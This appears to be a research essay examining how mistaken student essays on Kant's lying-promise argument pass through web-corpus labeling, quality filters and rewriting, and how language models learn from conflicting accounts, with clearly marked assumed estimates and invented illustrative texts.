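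Labeling pages by their content could identify coursework wherever it appears, but the main labeling schemes have no category for it. One such scheme, WebOrganizer, built by Wettig and colleagues, gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. It puts philosophy under the topic "Literature", along with linguistics and literary criticism. That topic makes up 4.9 percent of their 200-billion-token corpus, or about 10 billion tokens, but they don't say how much of it is philosophy.

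The topic "Education & Jobs" would not include the missing essays, because its instructions assign educational pages to the subject they teach. Ethics is also spread across topics. A paper on euthanasia could go under "Health", one on censorship under "Politics" and one on divine commands under "Religion".

None of the formats is for student essays. "Academic Writing" is for research papers and theses, and "Nonfiction Writing" includes essays only if they are by journalists or other professional writers. A homework answer would probably go under "Q&A Forum", along with Quora and Stack Exchange, and a study guide might count as a "Knowledge Article" or a "Tutorial". If a site shows only part of an essay, the page belongs under "Truncated".

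The large model that assigned the original labels gave one format a probability of at least 75 percent on 79 percent of pages. Wettig and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate it, and its labels matched the large model's on 91.8 percent of those pages. Student essays may often be among the other 21 percent, since they partly fit several formats but none well.

The labels in *Essential-Web* are more useful for a count because they follow the Dewey library system. Ethics is 17, and ethical systems are 171. But an essay on Kant might be labeled 193, the code for German philosophy, so a search would have to include both 17 and 193 and then check which pages discuss ethics. Each page can have a second subject label, which helps with that check.

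Anyone can access these pages without downloading the whole corpus. The dataset card for Essential AI's *Essential-Web* describes a one-trillion-token sample that the company has split by two-digit subject code. Each page comes with its web address, so a researcher could open the ethics portion and count the pages from known essay sites.

The labels for education level and technical correctness can't reliably identify bad undergraduate essays, because education level means the education a reader needs to follow the page. A professor's lecture notes and a sophomore's essay could both be "Undergraduate Level".

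The correctness label runs from "Technically Flawed" to "Exceptionally Correct". A small model of 0.5 billion parameters assigned it, after training on labels from a model of 32 billion parameters. To check the small model, Hojel and colleagues compared its labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the statistic

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the share of pages on which two labelers agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On a random sample of 2,017 pages, κ was 0.72 for correctness and 0.63 for the three-digit subject code.

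These scores give little information about misreadings of Kant. All the labelers were language models, so they could agree because they shared a misreading. Each could also give up to two labels, and any overlap counted as agreement. Hojel and colleagues also had six people label 1,150 pages for subject, page type, reasoning depth and education level, but not for correctness.

Even a perfect labeler might not flag the Sacramento essay. The scale defines "Mostly Correct" as technically correct with minor flaws or incomplete explanations, which reasonably describes an essay that gets the verdict and most of the steps right. Another labeler could choose "Not Applicable/Indeterminate", the option for pages without technical content. A better test would give the model pairs of essays that differ only in the reason they attribute to Kant and check whether the label changes.

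### An estimate with assumed numbers

Without a count, the number of flawed pages in a corpus the size of *Essential-Web* can only be a product of guesses:

flawed pages = all pages × ethics share × coursework share × error share.

Only the first number in the estimate, the corpus's 23.6 billion pages, is a measurement. Hojel and colleagues found 116 million mathematics pages, about 0.5 percent of the corpus. The middle estimate here assumes that ethics pages are a tenth as common, at 0.05 percent, which gives 11.8 million pages.

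The middle estimate's 5 percent coursework share is also an assumption. Reaching it would take 13 sites that each had eNotes's share of the humanities selection, though blogs and small sites could supply much of it instead.

The error in this example is the claim that Kant forbids lying promises because they would make society unhappy. The middle estimate is that 5 percent of ethics coursework contains this error, assuming that a quarter of the coursework explains Kant's argument and a fifth of those explanations contain the error. Teachers' anecdotes suggest that the error is common but don't give a rate.

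With these inputs, the corpus has 590,000 pages of ethics coursework, and 29,500 of them, or one in every 800,000 pages in the corpus, contain the error. The table shows how these estimates change when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values. All the percentages in the table are assumptions.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Flawed pages at low | Flawed pages at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
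| Ethics share of all pages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5,900 | 295,000 |
| Coursework share of ethics pages | 1% | 5% | 20% | 5,900 | 118,000 |
| Error share of coursework | 0.5% | 5% | 15% | 2,950 | 88,500 |

The estimated number of pages containing the error ranges from 118, if all three inputs are low, to 3.54 million, if all three are high. We therefore can't tell from the estimate whether the error is rare or common in absolute terms, though even the highest figure is only 0.015 percent of the corpus.

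The number of pages may also exceed the number of different essays, because *Essential-Web* can contain near copies from different snapshots. An essay could appear several times if the advertisements or footer on its page changed between crawls.

The share of ethics pages that are coursework would be fairly easy to estimate. If readers checked 1,000 random ethics pages and found that 50 were coursework, the estimate would be 5 percent, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The error share would take more work to estimate, because only some of those 50 pages would discuss the lying promise.

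### Coursework compared with other writing on ethics

The more relevant figure is coursework's share of the text on Kant and lying. Let *c* be the coursework share of ethics pages, *k* the share of coursework that explains Kant's argument about lying, and *o* the share of other ethics pages that explain it. Coursework then supplies

*ck* / (*ck* + (1 − *c*)*o*)

of all the explanations. The ethics share, which had the widest range in the table, cancels out.

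Suppose again that coursework makes up 5 percent of ethics pages (*c*) and that 25 percent of coursework pages explain the argument (*k*). If 2 percent of other ethics pages explain it, coursework supplies 40 percent of the explanations. If 10 percent do, coursework supplies 12 percent. Students can write a large share of the pages on a narrow topic even if they write a small share of all ethics pages, because courses assign the same few arguments every year and much other writing on ethics, such as company codes of conduct or news about scandals, never mentions Kant.

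A thousand students can each write an essay on a question that an encyclopedia answers in one article. Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot has 4.3 million Wikipedia pages, but they cover every subject in hundreds of languages, and only a few explain why Kant forbids lying promises. LibreTexts, the open textbook site, has 112,309 pages, and Project Gutenberg, which offers free copies of older books, has 102,175, also across all subjects.

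Counting pages understates the weight of books, however, because a 100,000-token book is as long as 50 essays of 2,000 tokens each. At that length, the 29,500 flawed essays in the middle estimate would contain 59 million tokens, as many as 590 books. But a book on ethics may spend only a page or two on the lying promise, while an essay may spend half its length on it. The best comparison would count the tokens in passages that explain the argument, on any kind of page.

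Papers are harder to compare because many philosophy journals are behind paywalls and WebOrganizer's "Academic Writing" category covers every field. Developers can also add books, papers and encyclopedias separately. Wettig and colleagues note that developers commonly add selected sites such as Wikipedia to a web crawl, but that these additions are small compared with the crawl.

### Coursework written by AI

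Text posted on essay sites since late 2022 may have come from a language model. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) examined almost half a million English pages that Common Crawl had saved since 2021. The researchers ran each page through Open Pangram, a program that looks for language patterns typical of AI. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over a third did.

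The two figures differ because much of the web is old. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) notes that an average over all pages understates the change in new writing. A corpus that goes back to 2013 contains even more old text, and 89 of the 101 snapshots in *Essential-Web* date from 2022 or earlier.

The program makes mistakes, as Pew Research Center acknowledges. It flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough idea of its false-alarm rate. By January 2026, it flagged 9.35 percent of .com pages and 4.59 percent of .org pages, so most of the increase is probably real. It flagged 1.03 percent of .edu pages, up from about 0.5 percent before ChatGPT. That sample had only 1,571 pages, so the change amounts to about eight pages and could be due to chance.

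Pew did not report on essay sites separately. Many of them are commercial, and The Next Web argues that commercial sites have the most to gain from cheap text that attracts search traffic. This applies well to essay mills, whose main cost is writing. The true share of AI-written text on such sites could be well above the .com average. Students who upload homework written with chatbots would add more.

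AI-written essays may not have changed the number of errors much so far. Suppose a hypothetical site has 1,000 essays, 300 of them posted since ChatGPT's release, and a model wrote 100 of those 300. If students make a certain error in 20 percent of their essays, the site would have had 200 essays with that error without AI. The total would be 185 if the model makes the error in 5 percent of its essays, and 230 if it makes it in half. The effect will grow as newer essays replace older ones, and its direction will depend on whether models explain Kant better than students do.

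AI could also make errors more uniform. Students may misunderstand Kant in many different ways, but a model that answers the same assignment a thousand times may repeat a single misreading in different words. Deduplication would therefore miss most of the repeats, and later models would train on them.

This makes it harder to tell where an error began. If a recent essay and a recent model make the same mistake, the model may have learned it from students, or the student may have copied it from a model. Crawl dates can help, because an essay must be at least as old as the first snapshot that contains it. ChatGPT could not have introduced a misreading that was already common in snapshots from 2019, but AI-written coursework would be a plausible source of one that became common only after 2022.

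## What quality filters keep and remove

A student essay in Common Crawl has to pass several filters before a model can learn from it. Dataset builders designed these filters mainly to remove spam, menus and gibberish, and the best-documented ones don't check a page's claims against any source. Whether an essay that misreads Kant passes therefore depends mostly on how the page is written and where it appears.

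Two invented texts can illustrate this. One is a fluent essay of 1,000 words in five paragraphs. It explains the categorical imperative, introduces the man who needs a loan, and concludes that his promise is wrong because a society full of lying promises would be miserable. The other is a forum post:

> ok so everyone says kant thinks lying is bad bc society would fall apart, thats not it. say i need cash and promise to pay u back but i know i wont. if everybody did that nobody would believe the promise, so id never get the money. my plan only works if other ppl dont do it. thats the contradiction. doesnt matter if ppl end up happy or not

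The post is clumsy, but it gives Korsgaard's practical reading of the contradiction and is right that happiness doesn't matter to the argument. Nobody appears to have run a pair like this through the filters, so the outcomes given for these two texts are predictions.

### Surface rules and deduplication

Surface rules filter pages by features such as length and punctuation. To choose rules for their FineWeb corpus, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot and looked for those that differed most. They tested 16 candidate rules by training models and kept three. These drop a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines contain at least 10 percent of its characters, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22 percent of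 the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent.

The essay should pass all three. The post has 69 words, more than the minimum of 50 in *Essential-Web*, but filters evaluate whole pages rather than single posts. If the page is a thread of 12 posts, each with a username, a date and a "Reply" button on separate lines, then 36 of its 48 lines (75 percent) are short, and the rule on short lines removes the whole thread. If text extraction strips those lines first, the thread probably survives.

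Surface rules don't remove informal writing in general. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. One filter, the set of rules DeepMind used for its model Gopher, removed 19 percent of pages from a group of sites whose owners typically use words such as "blog", but 47 percent from a group of fashion sites. A class blog therefore has a good chance of passing these rules.

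Deduplication can remove a corrected essay as a duplicate of the original. Suppose a teacher reposts the essay after replacing one 20-word sentence, the one that gives Kant's reason. FineWeb's program compares documents by their sequences of five words. The two versions share about 972 of these, and each has 24 that the other lacks, so their similarity is 972/1,020, or 0.95. FineWeb uses 14 groups of eight fingerprints, so the probability that the program matches the two versions is 1 − (1 − 0.95⁸)¹⁴, or almost exactly 1. It then keeps one of the matching documents at random. If ten sites host the original essay and one hosts the correction, the correction has a one in eleven chance of being kept.

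Penedo and colleagues removed copies only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times. An essay on a stable university site could have dozens of copies, while a thread on a forum that closed in 2015 would have only a few, even if the thread explains Kant more accurately. The team had first tried removing copies across all 96 snapshots, which cut the oldest ones by as much as 90 percent. When they tested this on the 2013 snapshot, models trained on the tenth they had kept did worse than models trained on the text they had removed, and the kept text contained more ads and lists of keywords.

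### Similarity to reference texts

Another kind of filter scores pages by how closely they resemble texts that the builders trust. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, its 2020 model, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from the same amount of ordinary Common Crawl text. The classifier gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighboring words, adds up the weights on a page, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It classified 91.7 percent of new text correctly.

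Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a score means. For a page *x*, an ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both kinds of text gives

*s*(*x*) = *p*ᵣ(*x*) / (*p*ᵣ(*x*) + *p*𝓌(*x*)),

where *p*ᵣ is the page's probability among the reference texts and *p*𝓌 its probability in the web crawl. A page that is three times as likely among the reference texts scores 0.75. Accuracy raises the score only if accurate pages use wording that is more common in the reference texts than on the web. The essay and the teacher's corrected version differ by about 20 words in 1,000, so the GPT-3 filter would presumably give them nearly the same score.

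Gururangan and colleagues used their replica filter to score 12,100 student essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and compared the scores with the official grades. The correlation was only 0.12, so grades account for about 1.4 percent of the variation in filter scores. The essay prompt mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether students should understand ideas rather than learn facts averaged 0.04.

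TOEFL graders assess students' English, not their factual accuracy, so this result doesn't directly show how the filter treats errors. It does suggest that the filter gives good and bad essays on the same question similar scores. Most essays on Kant's lying promise example share much of their vocabulary, so the filter would probably keep or remove them together.

The news test comes closer to measuring accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085). With samples this large, that *p*-value corresponds to a maximum gap of only about 2 percentage points between the cumulative distributions, so any real difference is small. One article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.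 The ratings apply to outlets rather than individual articles, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories, which could hide some effect of accuracy.

For the forum post, length and pronouns may matter more than the argument. In 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, Gururangan and colleagues found that doubling the length raised the quality score by about 9 percentage points, while using "I" or "you" lowered it by about 5. If the same pattern held for writing on Kant, the essay would score about 39 points higher than the post if the post had a page to itself. If the post were instead one of 12 equally long posts in a thread, the page would be almost as long as the essay, and the gap would shrink to about 8 points. This is a rough extrapolation, since neither text is a newspaper article.

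What a filter keeps also depends on its reference texts. When Lucy and colleagues used their version of the GPT-3 filter to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it removed 16 percent of pages from the "blog" group, which the Gopher rules had mostly kept. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, the filter kept 22 percent of pages from a group of research and university sites. A student essay on a university site may therefore be more likely to pass the filter than the same essay on a class blog.

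### A classifier for educational value

Educational classifiers seem better suited to coursework because their purpose is to find pages worth learning from. Penedo and colleagues built one to select FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The prompt describes five points, which the model awards one at a time. This table paraphrases them and predicts how the two texts would do:

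| Point | What the prompt asks for | Essay | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Some educational content, even if superficial, disorganized or incoherent | Yes | Probably |
| 3 | Coherent text that suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula | Probably | Probably not |
| 4 | Clear, consistent and focused text for grade school, like a textbook chapter | Probably not | No |
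| 5 | Outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning and thorough insights | No | No |

None of the five points mentions truth, accuracy or errors. The closest phrases are "appropriate for educational use" and "detailed reasoning", and a labeling model that detected the mistake about Kant could give the essay a lower score under either one. But the prompt contains no instruction to look for mistakes. Its criteria do include coherence and a clear style, which the essay has and the post lacks.

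The prompt also refers to grade school throughout. Penedo and colleagues chose this level because they didn't want the model to favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Kant is too advanced for grade school, but an introductory essay on him can still earn three points because the description of the third point explicitly allows concepts that are too complex. Study guides may score higher, since the description of the fourth point mentions "exercises and solutions".

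Llama was too expensive to run on all of FineWeb, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate it. An existing model first converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's content. The classifier multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to predict Llama's score. Penedo and colleagues trained it on 410,000 of the labeled pages and used the other 50,000 to check it. They rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or less than 9 percent.

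At this threshold, the classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of accepted pages that deserved acceptance, with recall (*R*), the share of deserving pages that the classifier accepted:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If precision and recall were both 82 percent, 18 of every 100 accepted pages would have scored below 3 with Llama. A page counts as deserving here only because Llama gave it at least 3 points. The figure therefore measures how well a small model imitates a larger one, so a classifier could reach 100 percent while repeating every mistake Llama makes.

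The mistake may be outside the text that the classifier scores. Its embedding model takes in at most 512 tokens, while a 1,000-word essay has well over 1,000. Unless someone splits the essay into parts, the classifier scores only the introduction and perhaps the start of the loan example. The mistake comes at the end, as in the Sacramento essay, and the opening has little to correct.

### A classifier trained on explanations

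*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of selecting training data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens by training models on each selection and testing them. The best filter tested was a simple classifier that uses pairs of neighboring words. Its reference texts came mainly from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers that consists largely of conversations with GPT-4, and ELI5 ("explain like I'm five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

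This filter, DCLM, learns what counts as quality from the examples, not from a prompt. Li and colleagues judged the examples by how well the resulting models scored on benchmarks. They found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for identifying good training data.

The forum post is more likely to pass DCLM's filter than FineWeb-Edu's because it explains an idea in everyday words, as ELI5 answers do. Its spelling may still count against it. The essay may also pass, because it looks more like a chatbot's answer to a homework question.

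Wettig and colleagues compared the two filters using WebOrganizer's page formats. For each filter, they selected the 30 billion tokens it scored highest from their corpus of 200 billion, or 15 percent overall. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the change in a format's share of the corpus, and the figure in parentheses is the approximate share of that format's tokens that the filter kept.

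| Format | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 4.2 times (63%) | 1.9 times (29%) |
| Academic writing | 3.6 times (54%) | 1.8 times (27%) |
| Nonfiction writing | 2.1 times (31%) | 1.7 times (25%) |
| Tutorials | 1.9 times (28%) | 1.4 times (21%) |
| Question-and-answer forums | 1.5 times (23%) | 3.2 times (48%) |
| Personal blogs | 0.7 times (11%) | 1.1 times (17%) |
| Comment sections, including discussion forums | 0.5 times (8%) | 1.5 times (22%) |

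Both filters favor academic writing, knowledge articles, tutorials and question-and-answer pages, but DCLM keeps almost three times as much text from discussion forums as the other filter. The same post could also be more likely to be kept if it appears on a question-and-answer site than in an ordinary thread.

These rates can change the share of misreadings even if a filter doesn't distinguish accurate pages from inaccurate ones. Suppose 200 fluent but mistaken essays and 200 accurate forum posts, all the same length, explain Kant's argument. If the essays pass at the rate for nonfiction writing and the posts at the rate for comment sections, FineWeb-Edu keeps 62 essays and 16 posts, which raises the mistaken share from 50 to 79 percent. DCLM keeps 50 essays and 44 posts, which raises it to 53 percent.

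Encyclopedias can offset this effect. If there are also 100 accurate knowledge articles, the mistaken share starts at 40 percent. FineWeb-Edu keeps 63 of those articles, and the share rises only to 44 percent. With DCLM, it rises to 41 percent. Either filter could also lower the share if most mistakes were in badly written posts. The result depends on which formats contain the errors, and nobody seems to have counted the errors by format.

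Wettig and colleagues caution that their categories don't capture factual errors or misspellings, which a filter that scores individual pages might detect. When they trained models on randomly chosen pages in the same mix of topics and formats that each filter had selected, the models achieved 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35 percent of DCLM's. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore came from the kinds of pages it selected rather than from choosing the better pages of each kind. More of DCLM's benefit came from choosing among pages of the same kind. It may have favored accurate pages, but it may equally have favored clear or well-spelled ones.

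### Pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, separated style from content more directly: they tried to change only the style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages to look like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep all the facts, add none, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

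| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that reached 3 after the original scored 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

One of the pages was a review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The original, a chatty first-person account, scored 0.52. The new version was no more educational, but it had a heading and described what "a user" had done, and it scored 2.76, which rounds up to a pass. A page about secret messages in binary code was already written for teachers, and its score barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

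The rewriting may have changed more than style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting on this scale must introduce some inaccuracies, and a rewrite can also organize a page better, which makes it more useful for teaching. But average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined, and it is hard to see how a model told to add nothing could have made so many pages more informative.

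Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also checked the labels that such classifiers learn from. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of a newer Llama model, a large difference when a single point can decide whether a page passes. However, the researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pages.

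Rewriting the forum post in neutral prose, with a heading such as "Kant's argument against false promises", would probably raise its score too, and might bring it up to the threshold without any change to its argument. The same kind of rewriting would also raise the score of a clumsy essay that misreads Kant.

### The case for filters

Filters improve models. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu, the filtered version. The model trained on the filtered text scored 37 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 33 percent for the other model. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, it scored 57 percent compared with 46 percent. Li and colleagues found that changing only the details of the filter could raise a larger model's MMLU score from 35 to 44 percent.

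Some of the benefit may extend to philosophy. Penedo and colleagues measured their models' perplexity on text from different sources. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. On Wikipedia's philosophy articles, perplexity fell from 14.2 with FineWeb to 12.9 with FineWeb-Edu. On a broad sample of Reddit, it rose from 23.8 to 29.9. The filtered corpus seems to train a model more on encyclopedic philosophy and less on the kind of discussion where the forum post would appear.

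A defender of filters can also argue that style is a reasonable guide to accuracy. Editors of encyclopedias and textbooks correct both grammar and facts, while spam is badly written and unreliable. Filtering the whole web for style should therefore raise average accuracy. The gains on factual benchmarks support this, since training on a corpus full of falsehoods would be unlikely to improve a model's answers about science.

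But this argument works best for comparing very different kinds of pages. Reliable and unreliable news articles look alike, and the GPT-3 filter could not tell them apart. Accurate and mistaken essays about Kant also look alike when both are fluent. A benchmark would not reveal the problem either, because a few thousand mistaken explanations of Kant's lying promise example could pass the filter without noticeably changing an average score over thousands of questions on other subjects.

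Nait Saada and colleagues suggest why filters can help without recognizing accurate text. They found that filtered data often improved benchmark results even when it made models worse at predicting the reference texts. They attribute this to the classifier mainly selecting pages unlike the noisy bulk of the web, rather than pages that closely resemble the references. They also proposed a test of true quality, which requires that training on clean text help a model predict even dirty text better than training on dirty text does. Artificially corrupted data passed this test, but the filter's rankings didn't. They conclude that the filter's scores reflect something closer to style or subject than to general quality.

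Removing noise in this sense leaves the mistaken essay in place, because the essay has complete sentences, a relevant subject and a clear structure.

### Correctness labels and rewriting

Builders could filter for accuracy by combining an educational score with a correctness label like the one in *Essential-Web*, or by adding a line about factual errors to the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Wettig and colleagues note that some researchers already use large models to rate pages for factuality. Current models are far more capable than the Llama model that labeled FineWeb-Edu, and they may catch more misreadings. But the labeling model would still need the whole essay as input, and the small classifier trained on its labels would have to learn a distinction that can depend on one sentence.

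A strict accuracy filter could also remove good philosophy. A classifier that learned to reject pages linking Kant's argument to bad consequences might reject Mill's criticism of Kant along with the student's mistake. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish a writer's account of Kant's view from the writer's criticism of it.

Many newer filters still don't select for accuracy directly. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier whose positive examples include pages that a language model scored above 4, instruction data, ELI5 answers, real teaching materials and textbook-style text written by models. Real teaching materials may contain fewer errors than student essays, but a classifier trained on them can still accept an essay because it sounds like a textbook.

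Other dataset builders rewrite pages as well as selecting them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite two earlier projects, one of them Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, that rewrote training data in the style of Wikipedia to improve it. The effect on the mistaken essay would depend on the prompt and on what the rewriting model knows. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's own prompt forbids new content, so a model that followed it would keep the misreading and express it in better prose. If the prompt allowed new content, a model that understands Kant might replace the appeal to misery with the real contradiction.

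That freedom is also risky, because a model that has learned the common misreading could replace the forum post's point about the failed loan with a warning about the collapse of society. According to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, the earlier projects set no explicit limits on what the rewriting model could change. Researchers could measure how often rewriting repairs errors and how often it adds them by having people who know Kant compare a sample of pages before and after rewriting.

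The order of filtering and rewriting also matters. In the earlier projects, the builders filtered first and rewrote only the pages that passed. With an educational filter, such a pipeline would probably discard the forum post for its style before a model could improve it, while the essay would pass and become even more polished.

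## How models learn from conflicting accounts

A web corpus used to train a model will contain both accounts of the lying promise. Some pages say that Kant forbids it because a society of liars would be miserable, and others say he forbids it because the man's plan would fail if everyone copied it. In simple cases, the mathematics of pretraining predicts what the model will learn from both, and experiments show where real models differ from that prediction.

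### Matching the frequencies

Suppose many texts contain the words "Kant thinks the lying promise is wrong because". A share *p* of them continue with the unhappy society, and the rest continue with the failed plan. A model gives the first continuation probability *q* and the second 1 − *q*. For each text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that came next. The average loss over these texts is

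*L*(*q*) = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this function is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model assigns probability *p* to the wrong continuation.

If 70 percent of the texts repeat an error about Kant, a model that gives the error a probability of 70 percent has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that gave it a probability of only 10 percent would be more accurate about Kant, but its average loss would be 1.64, and further training would push it toward the error. With more than two possible continuations, the average loss is still lowest when the probability of each one equals its share of the texts.

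*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model that learns from several people. If each person contributes equally, the best predictor is the average of their behavior. A model that samples its answers from that average can't do better overall than the best of those people.

Real models roughly match the frequencies in their training data, at least for kinds of text. Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested two base models in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*. The models' makers had published the mix of sources in their training data, such as books, computer code and Wikipedia. Mansour and Heckel had each model generate 2,048 texts, starting from a single random token, and used a classifier to estimate which source each text resembled. The proportions were close to those in the training data for most sources.

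Smaller differences between corpora also carry over to the models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell apart pages from three filtered web corpora, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and it was right 89.8 percent of the time. On text written by models that had each trained on one of these corpora, it was right 89.2 percent of the time. This suggests that a filter's preference for a certain kind of essay will affect how a base model writes. The experiment doesn't show that false claims spread the same way, because the classifier relies on formatting, vocabulary and subject matter.

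### One shared error or seven different ones

A chatbot can choose the most likely token at every step, a method called greedy decoding, instead of sampling from the probabilities it has learned. Developers can also lower the temperature setting, which makes sampling favor likely tokens more strongly. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

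When texts give two competing accounts, greedy decoding returns the more common one. If 51 percent of the texts give the wrong reason, the model gives that reason every time. With more than two accounts, the model still returns the most common one, even if far fewer than half of the texts give it.

Suppose 30 percent of texts explain Kant's argument correctly, and the other 70 percent divide evenly among seven different errors. Each error then appears in 10 percent of texts, so the correct account is the most common. If the other 70 percent all make the same error, that error is more common than the correct account. The table shows how often the model would give the correct account in each case.

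| Temperature | Seven different errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The overall error rate in the texts is the same in both columns. We therefore could not predict a model's answers from a survey that found 70 percent of student essays wrong about Kant, unless the survey also recorded which mistakes the students made.

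These calculations treat each account as a single unit, but a model generates one token at a time, so wording also matters. A misreading with a stock phrase has an advantage over a correct explanation that every writer words differently. Suppose 60 percent of texts are correct but are split equally among three openings, "nobody would", "his plan" and "the promise", while the other 40 percent all begin with "society would". Greedy decoding picks the most common first word, "society", and the model will then probably repeat the minority's mistake.

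### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the voting effect on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on human games from the website Lichess, including only players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at roughly 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a good move can be the most common choice in a position even if every player in the data makes serious mistakes elsewhere. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

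A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suggest this as the reason, since voting can't remove a weakness that all the players share. In their view, a player rated 1,000 resembles a stronger player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a player rated 1,500 compared with one rated 2,000.

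*Transcendence* deals with sources that make different errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared different errors with shared ones. Small models were trained from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, while in the other, a single false rule for each type of problem produced all the wrong solutions.

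A model that only matched frequencies would put half its probability on the correct solution in both versions. A model of 86 million parameters trained with random errors put 59.0 percent on the correct solution, compared with all the errors that could have occurred. A model of the same size trained with the false rule put 48.8 percent on it, slightly below half, mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Under greedy decoding, the first model solved 52.8 percent of test problems and the second solved 35.5 percent.

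The preference for correct solutions was modest, and three smaller models didn't show it on this corpus. Earlier research usually compared the correct solution with one error at a time. By that measure, the 86-million-parameter model does much better, preferring the correct solution in 87.4 percent of cases, but mostly because the probability of a random error is divided among 12 possible forms on average.

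It isn't clear why the random errors lost probability as a group. Krestnikov had expected models to prefer whichever set of solutions they could describe more compactly, since a correct method covers many problems while each random error has to be memorized. Two experiments designed to confirm this did not.

The frequency of consistent errors mattered a great deal. When 40 percent of solutions were correct and the rest followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. When 20 percent were correct, it preferred the false one in 90 percent. Random errors were less damaging. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution 20 percent, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent.

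Errors can also vary in predictable ways. In another test, one digit in the problem determined which error the wrong solution contained. A model of 474 million parameters put 43.4 percent of its probability on the correct solution, compared with 54.9 percent when the errors were random, although it still rated the correct solution above the particular error it had seen. Student errors may be similarly predictable. If most students make one mistake about lying and another about suicide, a model can predict the mistake from the topic.

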